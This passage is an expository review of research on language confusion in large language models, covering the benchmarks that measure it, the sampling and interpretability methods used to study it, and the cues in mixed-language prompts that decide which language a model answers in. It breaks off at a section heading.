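# How language models choose an output mode: evidence from language confusion and code-switching

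## What an output mode is and how a model could choose one

Large language models can write in dozens of languages, but they occasionally write in one the user did not want. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this error language confusion. It can affect a whole response, a line or a single word. In one of the paper's examples, a user writing in Korean asked Cohere's Command R for a short text on digital citizenship in words simple enough for primary school. The model answered in Korean, but in a sentence about visiting only safe websites, it wrote the English word "would" right after the Korean word for "we" and then continued in Korean. When another prompt asked Meta's Llama 3 in Japanese about the effects of rowing exercise, the model wrote an English article. Mistral's Mixtral began an answer in Chinese about the everyday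 uses of oil, switched to German partway through a list of cooking methods, and wrote the next sentence in German too.

A translator could fix all three answers without changing their content. Language is in this sense an output mode, meaning a property of the whole output that could change while the content stays roughly the same. Register, a text's level of formality, is another, and persona and speaker role may be too. An answer can have the right content in the wrong mode. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) describes models that understand an English question but reply in the language whose script dominates the prompt. It also suggests that the models with the richest multilingual training may be the most prone to this.

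People who speak two languages often alternate between them, which linguists call code-switching. *¿Sabes si viene un code-switch?* (Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Mira el sky" ("Look at the sky"). Spanish supplies the grammar, so it is the matrix language of the sentence. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) points out that human switching is typically intentional and often reflects identity, relationships and setting, whereas language confusion comes from a failure in the model. Some researchers call the model's error "unexpected code-switching". The text alone does not always show whether a switch is code-switching or language confusion. For example, writing "AI" in Latin letters in a Japanese text is not a mistake, whether a person or a model does it.

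Language confusion and code-switching both have an older literature. In machine translation, language confusion is called off-target translation. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that 77 percent of the off-target translations in its experiments were in English, the central language of the dataset, although a tag in the input named the target language. Researchers who study bilingual speech have long asked where in a sentence a speaker can switch languages. These "switch points" are far from random. Speakers slow down before them, and one switch makes another more likely.

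### Why language is a convenient case

Readers seldom disagree about whether a letter is in Korean, though they may disagree about whether it is formal enough. A program can also check the language. Language identification software labels whole lines, and the script is often enough to check a single word. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a Korean answer from Llama 3.1 that contains Ukrainian words, which a search for Cyrillic letters would find. Such checks made it possible to build the Language Confusion Benchmark, a large set of test prompts in 15 languages.

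Translation also lets researchers put the same question to a model in many languages and compare what happens inside it while keeping the content nearly constant. The control is imperfect because translations differ in length and some languages are much rarer in the training data than others. Still, there is no equally good control for persona, since rewriting a text in another character's voice usually changes the points it makes.

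Finally, a multilingual model has to write every sentence in some language or mixture of languages, so ordinary answers to ordinary questions provide evidence of how it chooses, including when it chooses wrongly. By contrast, when a prompt leaves tone or character open, the answer may be too bland to show which one the model adopted.

### How a model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the prompt and whatever it has written so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Choo and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ as a product:

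$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the output before it. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier words in the same way as it conditions on the user's.

The step from scores to probabilities has an adjustable setting, the temperature $T$. A token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

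so that a low temperature favours the front-runner and a high one evens out the field. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown" and five possible continuations, among them "fox" with a score of 0.75 and the Chinese word for fox with a score of −0.20. At a temperature of 0.3 "fox" has a probability of 77.5 percent and its Chinese equivalent 3.3 percent. At a temperature of 1 the figures are 36.5 and 14.1 percent. Many systems also discard the unlikely tail before drawing: they keep only the most probable tokens that together reach some threshold, a set known as the nucleus. With a threshold of 75 percent, the nucleus at the lower temperature contains "fox" alone. At the higher one the Chinese word gets in, and the system will draw it about one time in six.

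A word in the wrong language can therefore appear even when a word in the right language had the highest score. Marchisio and colleagues found such a case in Command R. While writing Chinese, the model produced the English token "called", which was only the third most likely option, with a probability of 0.221. They named the position of the first token in an unintended language the confusion point, by analogy with the switch point in linguistics.

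### Looking inside, and intervening

Between the incoming text and the scores lies a stack of layers, 36 of them in the model Qwen3-8B. For each token the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, through the stack. This is the residual stream. In the notation of Nie and colleagues, its value after layer $l$ is

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

which means that a layer adds to the stream without erasing it. The term $A$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $F$ comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, which consists of thousands of neurons (14,336 per layer in Llama 3 8B). Each neuron compares the stream with a pattern of its own and, depending on how well the two match, adds a larger or smaller amount of one fixed vector. The scores for the next token come from the stream as it leaves the last layer.

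Since so much of this is addition, researchers often look for directions, which are vectors such that the stream's extent along them tracks some property of the text. A direction that separates two languages is called a language axis. One way to look for a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the stream at some layer whether, say, the answer will be in Korean or English. A successful probe shows that the stream contains this information but not whether the model uses it, a limit that Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

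Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to re-express the residual stream as a sum of many features, with few active at once. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, describes SAEs for Qwen3-8B that represent the stream's 4,096 numbers with roughly 64,000 features and keep only 50 or 100 active per token. A language feature is active on text in one language and hardly active on text in any other. Its pre-activation is its value before the SAE sets negative values to zero, so it can show that a feature is close to becoming active.

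Probes and features only describe the stream, so researchers test causes by changing it while the model is running. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses whatever $d$ represents. *Qwen-Scope* reports that a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The developers found a highly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. In another case, they amplified a feature for classical Chinese while the model continued a story in modern Chinese, and the continuation shifted to a classical literary register. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting a neuron's output to zero, to see what depended on it.

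Successful steering shows that a direction can change the language, but strong steering may override whatever normally decides it. Ablation comes closer to testing the normal mechanism, though it can miss a component that has substitutes. Sawant and Krejčí describe such a case among induction heads, which are attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. When researchers remove the strongest head, weaker ones take over with almost no loss of accuracy.

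### Three pictures of the choice

Saying that a model "chooses" a language suggests that it decides at a particular moment, and it may. The model could set the language once, based on the prompt, and keep it for the whole response. Its architecture would permit this, because the model computes the residual streams of the prompt's tokens before it writes anything, and nothing it writes afterwards can change them. Those streams could contain information equivalent to "answer in Korean", which attention could copy to every later position.

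If the setting is fixed by the end of the prompt, a mistaken setting should put the whole answer in the wrong language, as in Llama 3's English article on rowing. A probe at the end of the prompt should predict the language of the whole answer. Forcing a foreign word into the middle of an answer should have little effect, because the model can still use the same setting to choose the next token. The stray "would" is compatible with a fixed setting if it was a sampling accident, since the answer returned to Korean immediately. Mixtral's German is harder to reconcile with a fixed setting.

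The product formula suggests a looser view, in which the language could change at any token. Tokens from several languages each have some probability, which depends on both the prompt and the output so far. Korean text makes more Korean likely, which would keep an answer in Korean without any stored setting. The same feedback would keep Mixtral in German once a few German words had appeared by mistake.

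This view predicts that lapses can start anywhere in an answer and are most common where candidate tokens from two languages have similar scores. Lowering the temperature should make lapses rarer, and replacing the first wrong token with a right one should correct much of what follows. Longer answers should also be more likely to contain a lapse. If every token carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, about 1 percent of 100-token answers would contain a lapse, and nearly 10 percent of 1,000-token answers. With feedback, the risks are not independent, so wrong-language tokens should come in runs.

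Research on bilingual speakers makes a similar distinction. According to *Proactive and Reactive Language Control in the Bilingual Brain*, speakers can prepare for a language when they know which one they will need, or adjust "on the fly" when they do not.

The output language could be a fixed setting or the result of a continuing competition between languages. These accounts differ on when the language can change, but neither specifies where in the network the model chooses it. There may be a central switch. Alternatively, many neurons, attention heads and features may each contribute a little towards one language or another, with their sum determining the output language. In that case, removing any single component should change almost nothing, while removing more and more should gradually weaken the model's ability to stay in the language. The components that matter for Turkish may also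 differ from those that matter for Arabic.

A single direction whose removal made the model lose all control of its language would be evidence against this picture. Many components might still contribute, but they would all write to one shared channel, which is close to a central switch. The picture is compatible with either account of timing, since many scattered components could fix a language at the outset or choose it again at each token.

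### Selection and maintenance

A model must work out which language the user wants and then stay in it. These tasks are called selection and maintenance here. Command R's "would" is a failure of maintenance, because the Korean sentences before it show that the model had selected Korean. Llama 3's English article looks like a failure of selection, though the model may have represented Japanese internally as the wanted language and then failed to produce Japanese tokens. Only evidence from inside the network can distinguish these possibilities.

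Choosing the right language is harder for some prompts than for others. Some prompts name the language ("Reply in Turkish"). Others imply it, since someone who writes in Hindi normally expects a reply in Hindi. *OLA* (2026) focuses on prompts that mix languages without specifying one for the reply, so the model has to infer it from context. A model could follow explicit instructions perfectly and still do badly on these prompts.

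Theories of bilingual speech make a comparable division. Green and Abutalebi (2013), in *Language control in bilinguals*, distinguish eight control processes and list maintaining a goal separately from engaging in a new task. The accounts of timing disagree about whether a language model has anything that works like such a goal. If the model uses a fixed setting, all the difficulty lies in selecting it, and maintenance only requires reading the setting again. If the modes are in a running contest, selection is just the start of that contest, so the same components should handle both selection and maintenance. If researchers found some components that matter only for the first token of an answer and others that matter only later, the contest could not be the whole explanation.

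## Measuring whether a model answers in the right language

A single answer in the wrong language could be due to chance or a systematic fault, so researchers count errors over thousands of prompts. Their counts depend heavily on what they treat as an error and whether they judge whole responses, lines, words or characters.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to make such counts easy to produce and repeat. Its 15 languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In its 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one of these languages and expects an answer in the same language. In one, the user asks in Spanish how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English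 but requests an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for instance with the words "Respond in French".

The team took most prompts from existing collections and had annotators write the rest. They removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or equations, because language identification software works poorly on such text. In the main test, each model generated at most 100 tokens per prompt, with a temperature of 0.3 and a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.75.

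A program then split each answer into lines and ran fastText, a free language identification tool, on every line of more than four words. No available tool could label single words reliably, so the team wrote two rules. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, the program looked for words from an English dictionary, excluding capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looked for characters from any other script.

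Let $R$ be the set of all responses, $E_L$ the responses with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

Both rates are strict, since one bad line or word fails the whole response. The WPR ignores responses that have already failed on a line, because a wrong line nearly always contains wrong words too. This makes it easy to misread. Suppose a model receives 100 Arabic prompts and answers 99 of them in English. Its LPR is 1 percent, but its WPR is 100 percent if the only Arabic answer contains no English word. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR), which stays close to the lower value:

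$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 100}{1 + 100} \approx 2 \text{ percent}$$

On cross-lingual prompts, the base version of Command R, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, had an LPR of 1.1 percent and a WPR of 100 percent. An ordinary average of the two would be about 50.5 percent.

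### What the benchmark found in 2024

Llama 3 70B had an average LPR of 46.0 percent on monolingual prompts. It passed every English prompt and 98.3 percent of the Spanish ones, but only 23.0 percent of the Hindi ones and none of the Korean ones. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 99.0 percent, about the same as GPT-4o and Command R.

All twelve models had lower averages on cross-lingual prompts. Llama 3.1 fell to 81.4 percent, GPT-4o to 92.4 and Command R to 68.1. Part of this gap comes from the choice of prompts. A third of the cross-lingual prompts are complex requests with several parts and a median length of 159 words, and the monolingual set has nothing comparable. GPT-4o passed about 97.5 percent of the simpler cross-lingual prompts and 82.1 percent of the complex ones. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern by length among the complex prompts, so they attribute the difficulty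 to complexity. For Llama 3, explicitly requesting a language helped in some cases. Its Hindi pass rate was 46.4 percent on cross-lingual prompts, twice the monolingual figure.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, explains much of Llama's language confusion. Across six languages including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an LPR of 94.7 percent and the tuned version 12.1 percent. The team tested this explanation by tuning Command R's base version. English-only examples lowered its monolingual LPR from 86.2 to 77.8 percent, while a mixture with 10 percent multilingual data raised it to 98.3 percent. Tuning can evidently teach a model to answer in English, and a small share of multilingual data prevents this.

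Further training on preferences between answers lowered the WPR from 98.7 percent in the base model to 90.9 percent with English data and 93.4 percent with half multilingual data. The model tuned with multilingual data was better than the base model at writing whole lines in the right language but worse at keeping English words out of them.

Temperature also affected WPR more than LPR. Command R's monolingual WPR was 97.2 percent at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, and 86.5 percent at a temperature of 1 (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 83.5). For Japanese and Chinese it fell below 75 percent. Monolingual LPR stayed between 96.8 and 98.9 percent across all the temperatures and nucleus sizes tested. We would expect this pattern if the prompt largely determines the main language of an answer and random sampling produces many of the stray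 words. Sampling cannot produce all of them, though, since nearly 3 percent of the answers at temperature 0 still contained one.

### Counting characters from the wrong script

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the scripts in a model's output instead of using the benchmark, because some of the benchmark's prompts call for natural code-switching and its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. The paper's test set, FLORES-NO-LATIN, is drawn from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with human translations. It contains English sentences whose translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai have no Latin letters. A model's translation counts as an error if it contains even one Latin letter or one Chinese or Japanese character.

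The rates for five leading models of 2025 were low, but only one of them reached zero on either count:

| Model | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Responses with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-8B put Latin letters into 12.1 percent of its translations and Chinese or Japanese characters into 4.5 percent. Newer versions were not always better. An earlier DeepSeek v3 had a rate of 0.14 percent for Latin letters, about a fifth of v3.1's, and 0.57 percent for Chinese or Japanese characters, about half of v3.1's. The rates for Latin letters are probably a little too high, because a translator can reasonably leave a name in Latin letters even where the reference translation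 does not.

Checking which script a model writes in cannot distinguish French from English, because both use the Latin alphabet. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B summarise texts in eight languages and measured errors in the same output by token, by line and by response. For French, a check of each token's script gave an error rate of 0.24 percent, while fastText classified 47 percent of lines as being in the wrong language. When the prompt named French explicitly, the line-level error rate fell to 0.39 percent, while the token-level rate rose slightly to 0.26 percent.

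### Models from 2026

Researchers still use the Language Confusion Benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), for example, uses its line-level pass rate to test whether worked examples in one language disrupt answers in another. But the best models have little room left to improve on the benchmark in widely used languages, and newer measurements cover other cases.

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.5 397B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 141 languages on longer writing tasks, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice. They grouped the languages into six classes by how much text and data exist for each, and used GlotLID to identify the language of each output. In the best-resourced class, all five models used the right language all or nearly all of the time. In the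 class with the fewest resources, Gemini did so 89.3 percent of the time, Claude 86.8, Qwen 76.5, GPT-5.4 73.9 and Llama 69.6.

Some of these failures come from the detector. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran GlotLID on genuine samples from the poorest class, it gave the expected label to 90.0 percent of them. Gemini and Claude scored almost as well as this genuine text, so their remaining errors may be the detector's mistakes. GPT-5.4's shortfall is too large to explain this way, but it could still reflect weak command of a language rather than a wrong choice, since a clumsy attempt at a rare language can look like a neighbouring one. In the audit for the shorter tasks, which covered 201 languages, GlotLID matched the known label for only 81.4 percent of samples and reached no decision for 9.1 percent. Some of the mismatches arose only because GlotLID and the dataset label dialects and scripts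 differently.

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) separately varied the language of the instruction, the material and the requested response for 20 models, including GPT-5.4. The response language mattered most. The average "contamination ratio", a measure of foreign material in the output, was 0.067 for Chinese responses and 0.023 for English ones.

Benchmarks can also miss an error because nobody thought to write the prompt that triggers it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, describes early versions that answered some entirely English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an unhappy user who was drinking vodka at three in the morning. The system card does not say how often such errors occurred. Ordinary English questions would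 probably not have revealed the problem, since even Llama 3 answered all of those in English in 2024.

A low failure rate can still mean many errors. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that if ChatGPT handles 2 billion queries a day, a 2 percent failure rate would produce more than 40 million wrong-language answers daily. This assumes that the failure rate is the same for everyday queries as for the benchmark, which consists almost entirely of requests for languages other than English.

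### Where detection goes wrong

Language identification needs enough text, so the Language Confusion Benchmark skips lines of four words or fewer, and a two-word heading in the wrong language passes. Its word-level rules would also miss the Ukrainian words in Llama 3.1's Korean answer, because in Korean they check only for English. They miss an English word in a French answer too, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

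Tools that identify the language of single words have improved. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) combines several of them and labels 93.3 percent of words correctly on its validation set. That accuracy is good enough to estimate how much of a text is in each language, but not to decide whether every word is in the right one. A 100-word answer written entirely in the right language would receive about seven wrong labels. If the mistakes were independent, only one such answer in a thousand would pass a test that allows no foreign words.

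Even a perfect detector would need a rule for names and technical terms, and a reported error rate means little unless readers know that rule. Choo and colleagues measured the rule's effect on the pass rate, using four small models that answered in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They found that 96.68 percent of responses passed when they treated English words as neutral, and 63.27 percent passed when they counted every English word as an error. The lenient rule would miss the stray "would" in Command R's Korean, while the strict one would count a Japanese writer's use of "AI" as an error.

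Loanwords are harder still, because their status depends on the community that uses them. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, collected more than 420,000 Kazakh and Russian texts from the messaging service Telegram and other sites. Everyday Kazakh contains many Russian loanwords, spelled in Cyrillic exactly as in Russian, so standard tools labelled ordinary Kazakh sentences as mixed. Savelyev attributes this to the definition of "mixed" as well as the tools, and reserves the label for texts that switch language between clauses.

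Using a language model as the judge does not remove the difficulty. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) found that models often confuse loanwords with code-switches. The models labelled the English "really" in a Northern Kurdish sentence as a loanword, although it had not been adapted to Kurdish at all. Precision improved when the prompt explained the distinction.

Answering in the wrong language can also distort measurements of what a model knows. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* placed an irrelevant Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B then used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58 percent of its answers. When answers were automatically scored against the English ones, the share of confident wrong answers appeared to rise from 41.6 to 71.0 percent. But 120 of the answers counted as wrong were correct but in the wrong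 script, such as "Colombia" in Devanagari. Without them the share was 47.0 percent, so most of the apparent loss of knowledge was an error of output mode. Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem of missing language errors, because the model only picks a letter.

### Measuring selection and maintenance separately

To find out how often a model selects the wrong language, it is enough to ask which language dominates each response. *LinguaMap* (2026) does this with the formula

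$$\text{Language consistency} = \frac{N_{\text{match}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses and $N_{\text{match}}$ is the number whose main language is the intended one. It scores the correctness of the answer separately, so a model gets credit for solving a problem even if it replies in the wrong language. Such a measure hardly notices a stray word, and *OLA* accordingly supplements its response-level rate by reading answers for switches in mid-sentence or even mid-word.

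Line-level rates combine both kinds of error. Llama 3's English article on rowing fails because the whole answer is in the wrong language, and Mixtral's list of cooking methods fails because it drifted from Chinese into German. Checking the language of the first line would tell these cases apart. The WPR is closer to a pure measure of maintenance, but it excludes any lapse that fills a line, including Mixtral's, so it misses the longest failures of maintenance.

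The results of Ukarapol and colleagues for Hindi show how much the measures can differ. When the prompt named the language, fastText assigned only 0.4 percent of Llama 3's summaries to another language if it classified each summary as a whole, but the average error was 8.6 percent when it classified them line by line. This suggests that the model almost always selected Hindi but often failed to keep to it, although fastText may have misclassified some short lines.

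The measured rate of short lapses also depends on whether one counts words or responses. Choo and colleagues also report a "word pass rate", but it is the share of all words that are acceptable, whereas the benchmark's WPR is a share of responses. With English treated as neutral, 99.92 percent of the words their four models wrote were acceptable. The unacceptable words, about one in 1,250, were spread across about one response in 30. The share of responses better reflects how often a reader meets an error, but the share of words is better for comparing models that write at different lengths.

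A model also has to stay in the right language throughout its answer, and a single percentage cannot show when it lapses. The Language Confusion Benchmark stops each answer after 100 tokens, so it cannot detect later lapses. This limit also slightly favours models with short tokens, because they write less text before reaching it. For models that reason at length before they answer, *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately.

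*SEATauBench* (2026) follows AI agents through conversations with simulated users in Southeast Asian languages and records the share of turns in the wrong language by position in the conversation. The pattern fits errors that accumulate from turn to turn better than a constant risk per turn. Feedback from a model's own earlier output would produce such accumulation. But the pattern could also arise because only long conversations have late turns, and conversations may run long because they are already going badly.

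## Finding which cues in a prompt decide the language

Prompts with conflicting cues reveal more about how a model chooses its output language than prompts whose cues agree. When a user writes entirely in Korean and wants a Korean answer, the model could answer correctly by following any of the cues. Bilingual users naturally write prompts with conflicting cues and seldom say which language they want back. *OLA* examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that users named the output language in only 45, many of which were requests for translation.

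### Two kinds of mixed prompt

*OLA* introduces a benchmark with two settings. In the simple setting, one language (the matrix language) supplies the grammar and the other supplies a few noun phrases. The expected answer is in the matrix language. For example, one prompt asks in English why people do warm-up sets before the main exercise, but uses the Korean words for "warm-up sets" and "exercise", so the answer should be in English. The team left out requests such as "Write an essay about...", or turned them into questions, because annotators in a pilot expected different answer languages depending on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean.

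In the complex setting, the instruction is in one language and the text it concerns is in the other, so the expected language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English passage expects the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for a revision of an English draft expects the revision in English. A model that always follows the language of the instruction, or always that of the text, will therefore fail on one of these tasks. Each instruction appears both before and after its text.

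Six annotators, three native speakers of each language, imagined that they had written the prompts and chose the language they would expect the answer to be in. The team kept a prompt or template only if at least two annotators agreed, which left 537 simple prompts and 1,110 complex ones. For over 90 percent of these prompts, annotators said that an answer in the other language would make them reject it or specify the language next time. Because the team discarded the contested prompts, the benchmark tests models only where people share an expectation and does not show how often people agree about mixed prompts in general.

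### Choosing a language and being able to write it

The team tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters each (Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1). An answer passed if its main language was correct, so a stray word in another language did not count as an error. Pass rates ranged from 60.9 to 85.8 percent in the simple setting and from 57.9 to 68.0 percent in the complex one. When the team added an instruction naming the language, such as "Respond in Korean", all five models came close to 100 percent.

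This comparison separates selection from ability because both conditions use the same question and mixture of languages and differ only in the added instruction. If a model's English were too weak to answer the question, naming English would not help. The errors must therefore arise mainly because the model has to work out which language the user wants. The instruction could also help with maintenance, since the model can attend to it at every token. But when a simple prompt called for English, most failed answers were in the wrong language from the beginning, and almost no answer started wrong and then recovered. Help with maintenance cannot explain why the instruction corrects answers that previously went wrong at the first word.

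Answers that start in the wrong language and stay there are consistent with both a language setting that is fixed once and languages that keep competing throughout the answer, so we can't use the timing of these errors to tell which account is correct.

The failures also occurred mostly when the grammar was English. When the grammar was Korean, the models almost always answered in Korean. With English grammar, Qwen answered in English 75.2 percent of the time, OLMo 57.4, EXAONE 52.3, GPT-5.1 24.4 and Gemini 21.7. Gemini's average of about 61 percent therefore combines a nearly perfect result for Korean grammar with a very poor one for English.

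*OLA* found the same bias in two other language pairs. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 percent of the time when an English sentence contained Chinese phrases, but it answered in Chinese 99.3 percent of the time when a Chinese sentence contained English phrases. When an English sentence contained Indonesian phrases, it answered in English 16.9 percent of the time. Indonesian, like English, uses the Latin alphabet, so a change of script cannot fully explain the bias. The team checked the grammar of these additional prompts but did not have native speakers confirm the expected language.

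A few foreign nouns can evidently outweigh an English sentence. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found that steering toward English is more stable than steering away from it. The two results are compatible because here the prompt itself supplies evidence for the other language.

The cause may lie in the training data, where *OLA* suggests that most code-switched examples may have non-English answers. Koreans often use English technical terms in Korean sentences, but few people use Korean nouns in English sentences. A model trained on such text could learn to answer in Korean whenever a prompt contains any Korean, a rule that would seldom fail during training.

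### Script, word position and grammar

*OLA* looked for these cues in the simple prompts with English grammar, since the others almost always received Korean answers. Prompts with a larger share of Latin letters received English answers more often, and those with a larger share of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, received Korean answers more often. The language of the last word also predicted the answer's language in every model, whatever the word's grammatical role, but the language of the first word did not.

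These are correlations, and the two cues overlap because a Korean last word also raises the share of Hangul. The first-word result may also be weak evidence. Inserting Korean noun phrases leaves question words such as "what" in English, so few prompts may have begun in Korean. Moving one Korean phrase from the middle of a sentence to the end would test position more cleanly. The complex setting allows a similar comparison, with the same instruction before the text in one version and after it in another. When the expected answer was in Korean, most prompts succeeded in both versions. When it was in English, many more failed in both, but among the rest the order mattered about as little as it did for Korean. A preference for whatever comes last therefore cannot explain most of the errors in this setting.

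Models might rely on script because they fail to register the grammar. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, found that they do register it. They took a mixed question $q_c$ and two translations of it, one entirely in English ($q_s$) and one entirely in the other language ($q_t$), and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each. They then computed an "anchor bias" at each layer:

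$$\text{AB} = s(q_s, q_c) - s(q_t, q_c)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two averages, adjusted for the similarity of unrelated questions. A positive value means the mixed question is closer to its English version. Across ten models, the mean in the upper half of the layers was +0.246 for questions with English grammar and −0.320 for questions with the other language's grammar.

Questions with English grammar also contained more English words, which could have produced the same difference. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in two models with questions in which 45 to 55 percent of the tokens were English. The gap shrank but remained. Putting English words in Korean order lowered the anchor bias from 1.00 to 0.65, while putting Korean words in English order moved it only from −1.00 to −0.88. The language of the words set the direction of the bias, and the grammar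 changed its strength. The experiment tested how models represent a question, not which language they answer in, but it suggests that the network has access to information about grammar even when that information does not decide the output.

*Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed grammar more closely than in *OLA*. The study placed *OLA*'s simple prompts after an invented conversation and tested two smaller models, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5 9B. Both mostly answered in the matrix language of the last question, though some lopsidedness remained. EXAONE used English grammar in only about 2 percent of its answers to Korean-grammar questions from users with limited Korean, but used Korean grammar in about 19 percent of its answers in the reverse case. The study used different models from *OLA*, added a conversation and identified the language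 by a different method, and any of these changes could explain why grammar counted for more.

The language a user needs may not match the script or grammar of the question. In the conversations written for Jang and colleagues, users revealed their language background indirectly, for instance by asking for simpler explanations or failing to understand an idiom. The study's criterion called for an answer built on the user's first language or, if the user had native command of both languages, on the matrix language of the question. By this standard, a model that follows the question's grammar can choose the wrong language. The two models answered in almost the same way whether the user's command of the second language was limited, adequate or native.

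People did not fully agree with the criterion either. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose suitable answers for the invented users, 70.6 percent of their choices met the criterion overall, and 81.4 percent did for users with a limited second language. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had explicit rules for choosing the language, met it 63.2 percent of the time when it had to infer the user's background and 78.2 percent when the prompt stated it. About 15 points of the model's shortfall therefore came from having to infer the background, but it still often broke the rules when the background was stated.

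### Earlier turns and retrieved documents

A cue can also come from earlier in the conversation. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then changed the language only in the user's last message. When the conversation had been in English and the last message was not, all five models answered in the new language 88 to 99 percent of the time. When the user switched back to English, the models behaved very differently:

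| Model | Answers in English after a switch to English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 0.8% |

The last message was entirely in English, so the models did not have to work out the matrix language of a mixed sentence. They also solved the tasks about as well as before, which shows that they understood the message. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to policy, with GPT-5 giving priority to the latest message and Claude and Command R+ to the established language. A system prompt telling the model to reply in the language of the latest message left Claude at 7.1 percent. Unlike *OLA*'s successful instruction, this prompt did not name the language.

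Claude's tendency to keep using the earlier language explains only part of its behaviour. It also seems to favour some languages over others, with English among the less favoured in these tests. When a conversation changed from Spanish to Arabic, Claude switched to Arabic 81.3 percent of the time, but when the change was from Arabic to Spanish, it switched to Spanish only 19.2 percent of the time.

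Retrieved documents can instead shift answers toward English. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions along with documents containing the answers, and varied only the language of the documents. In one test that called for Chinese answers, replacing Chinese documents with English ones lowered the share of answers in Chinese from 92.0 to 68.4 percent. When an answer left the intended language, it usually switched to English, even if the documents were in Arabic or Russian, and the switch often came partway through the answer.

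This looks like the opposite of *OLA*'s result, but Li and colleagues explicitly named the output language in their prompts. The models therefore had little to infer, and many of the errors were probably failures to maintain that language. Some may not have been changes of mode, since inconsistent spellings of names made up roughly 55 to 74 percent of the errors in their classification. The models were also older and much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. Given these differences, the two results suggest that a model can favour a language other than English when selecting its output language and still slip into English while writing.

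### Asking the model to decide first

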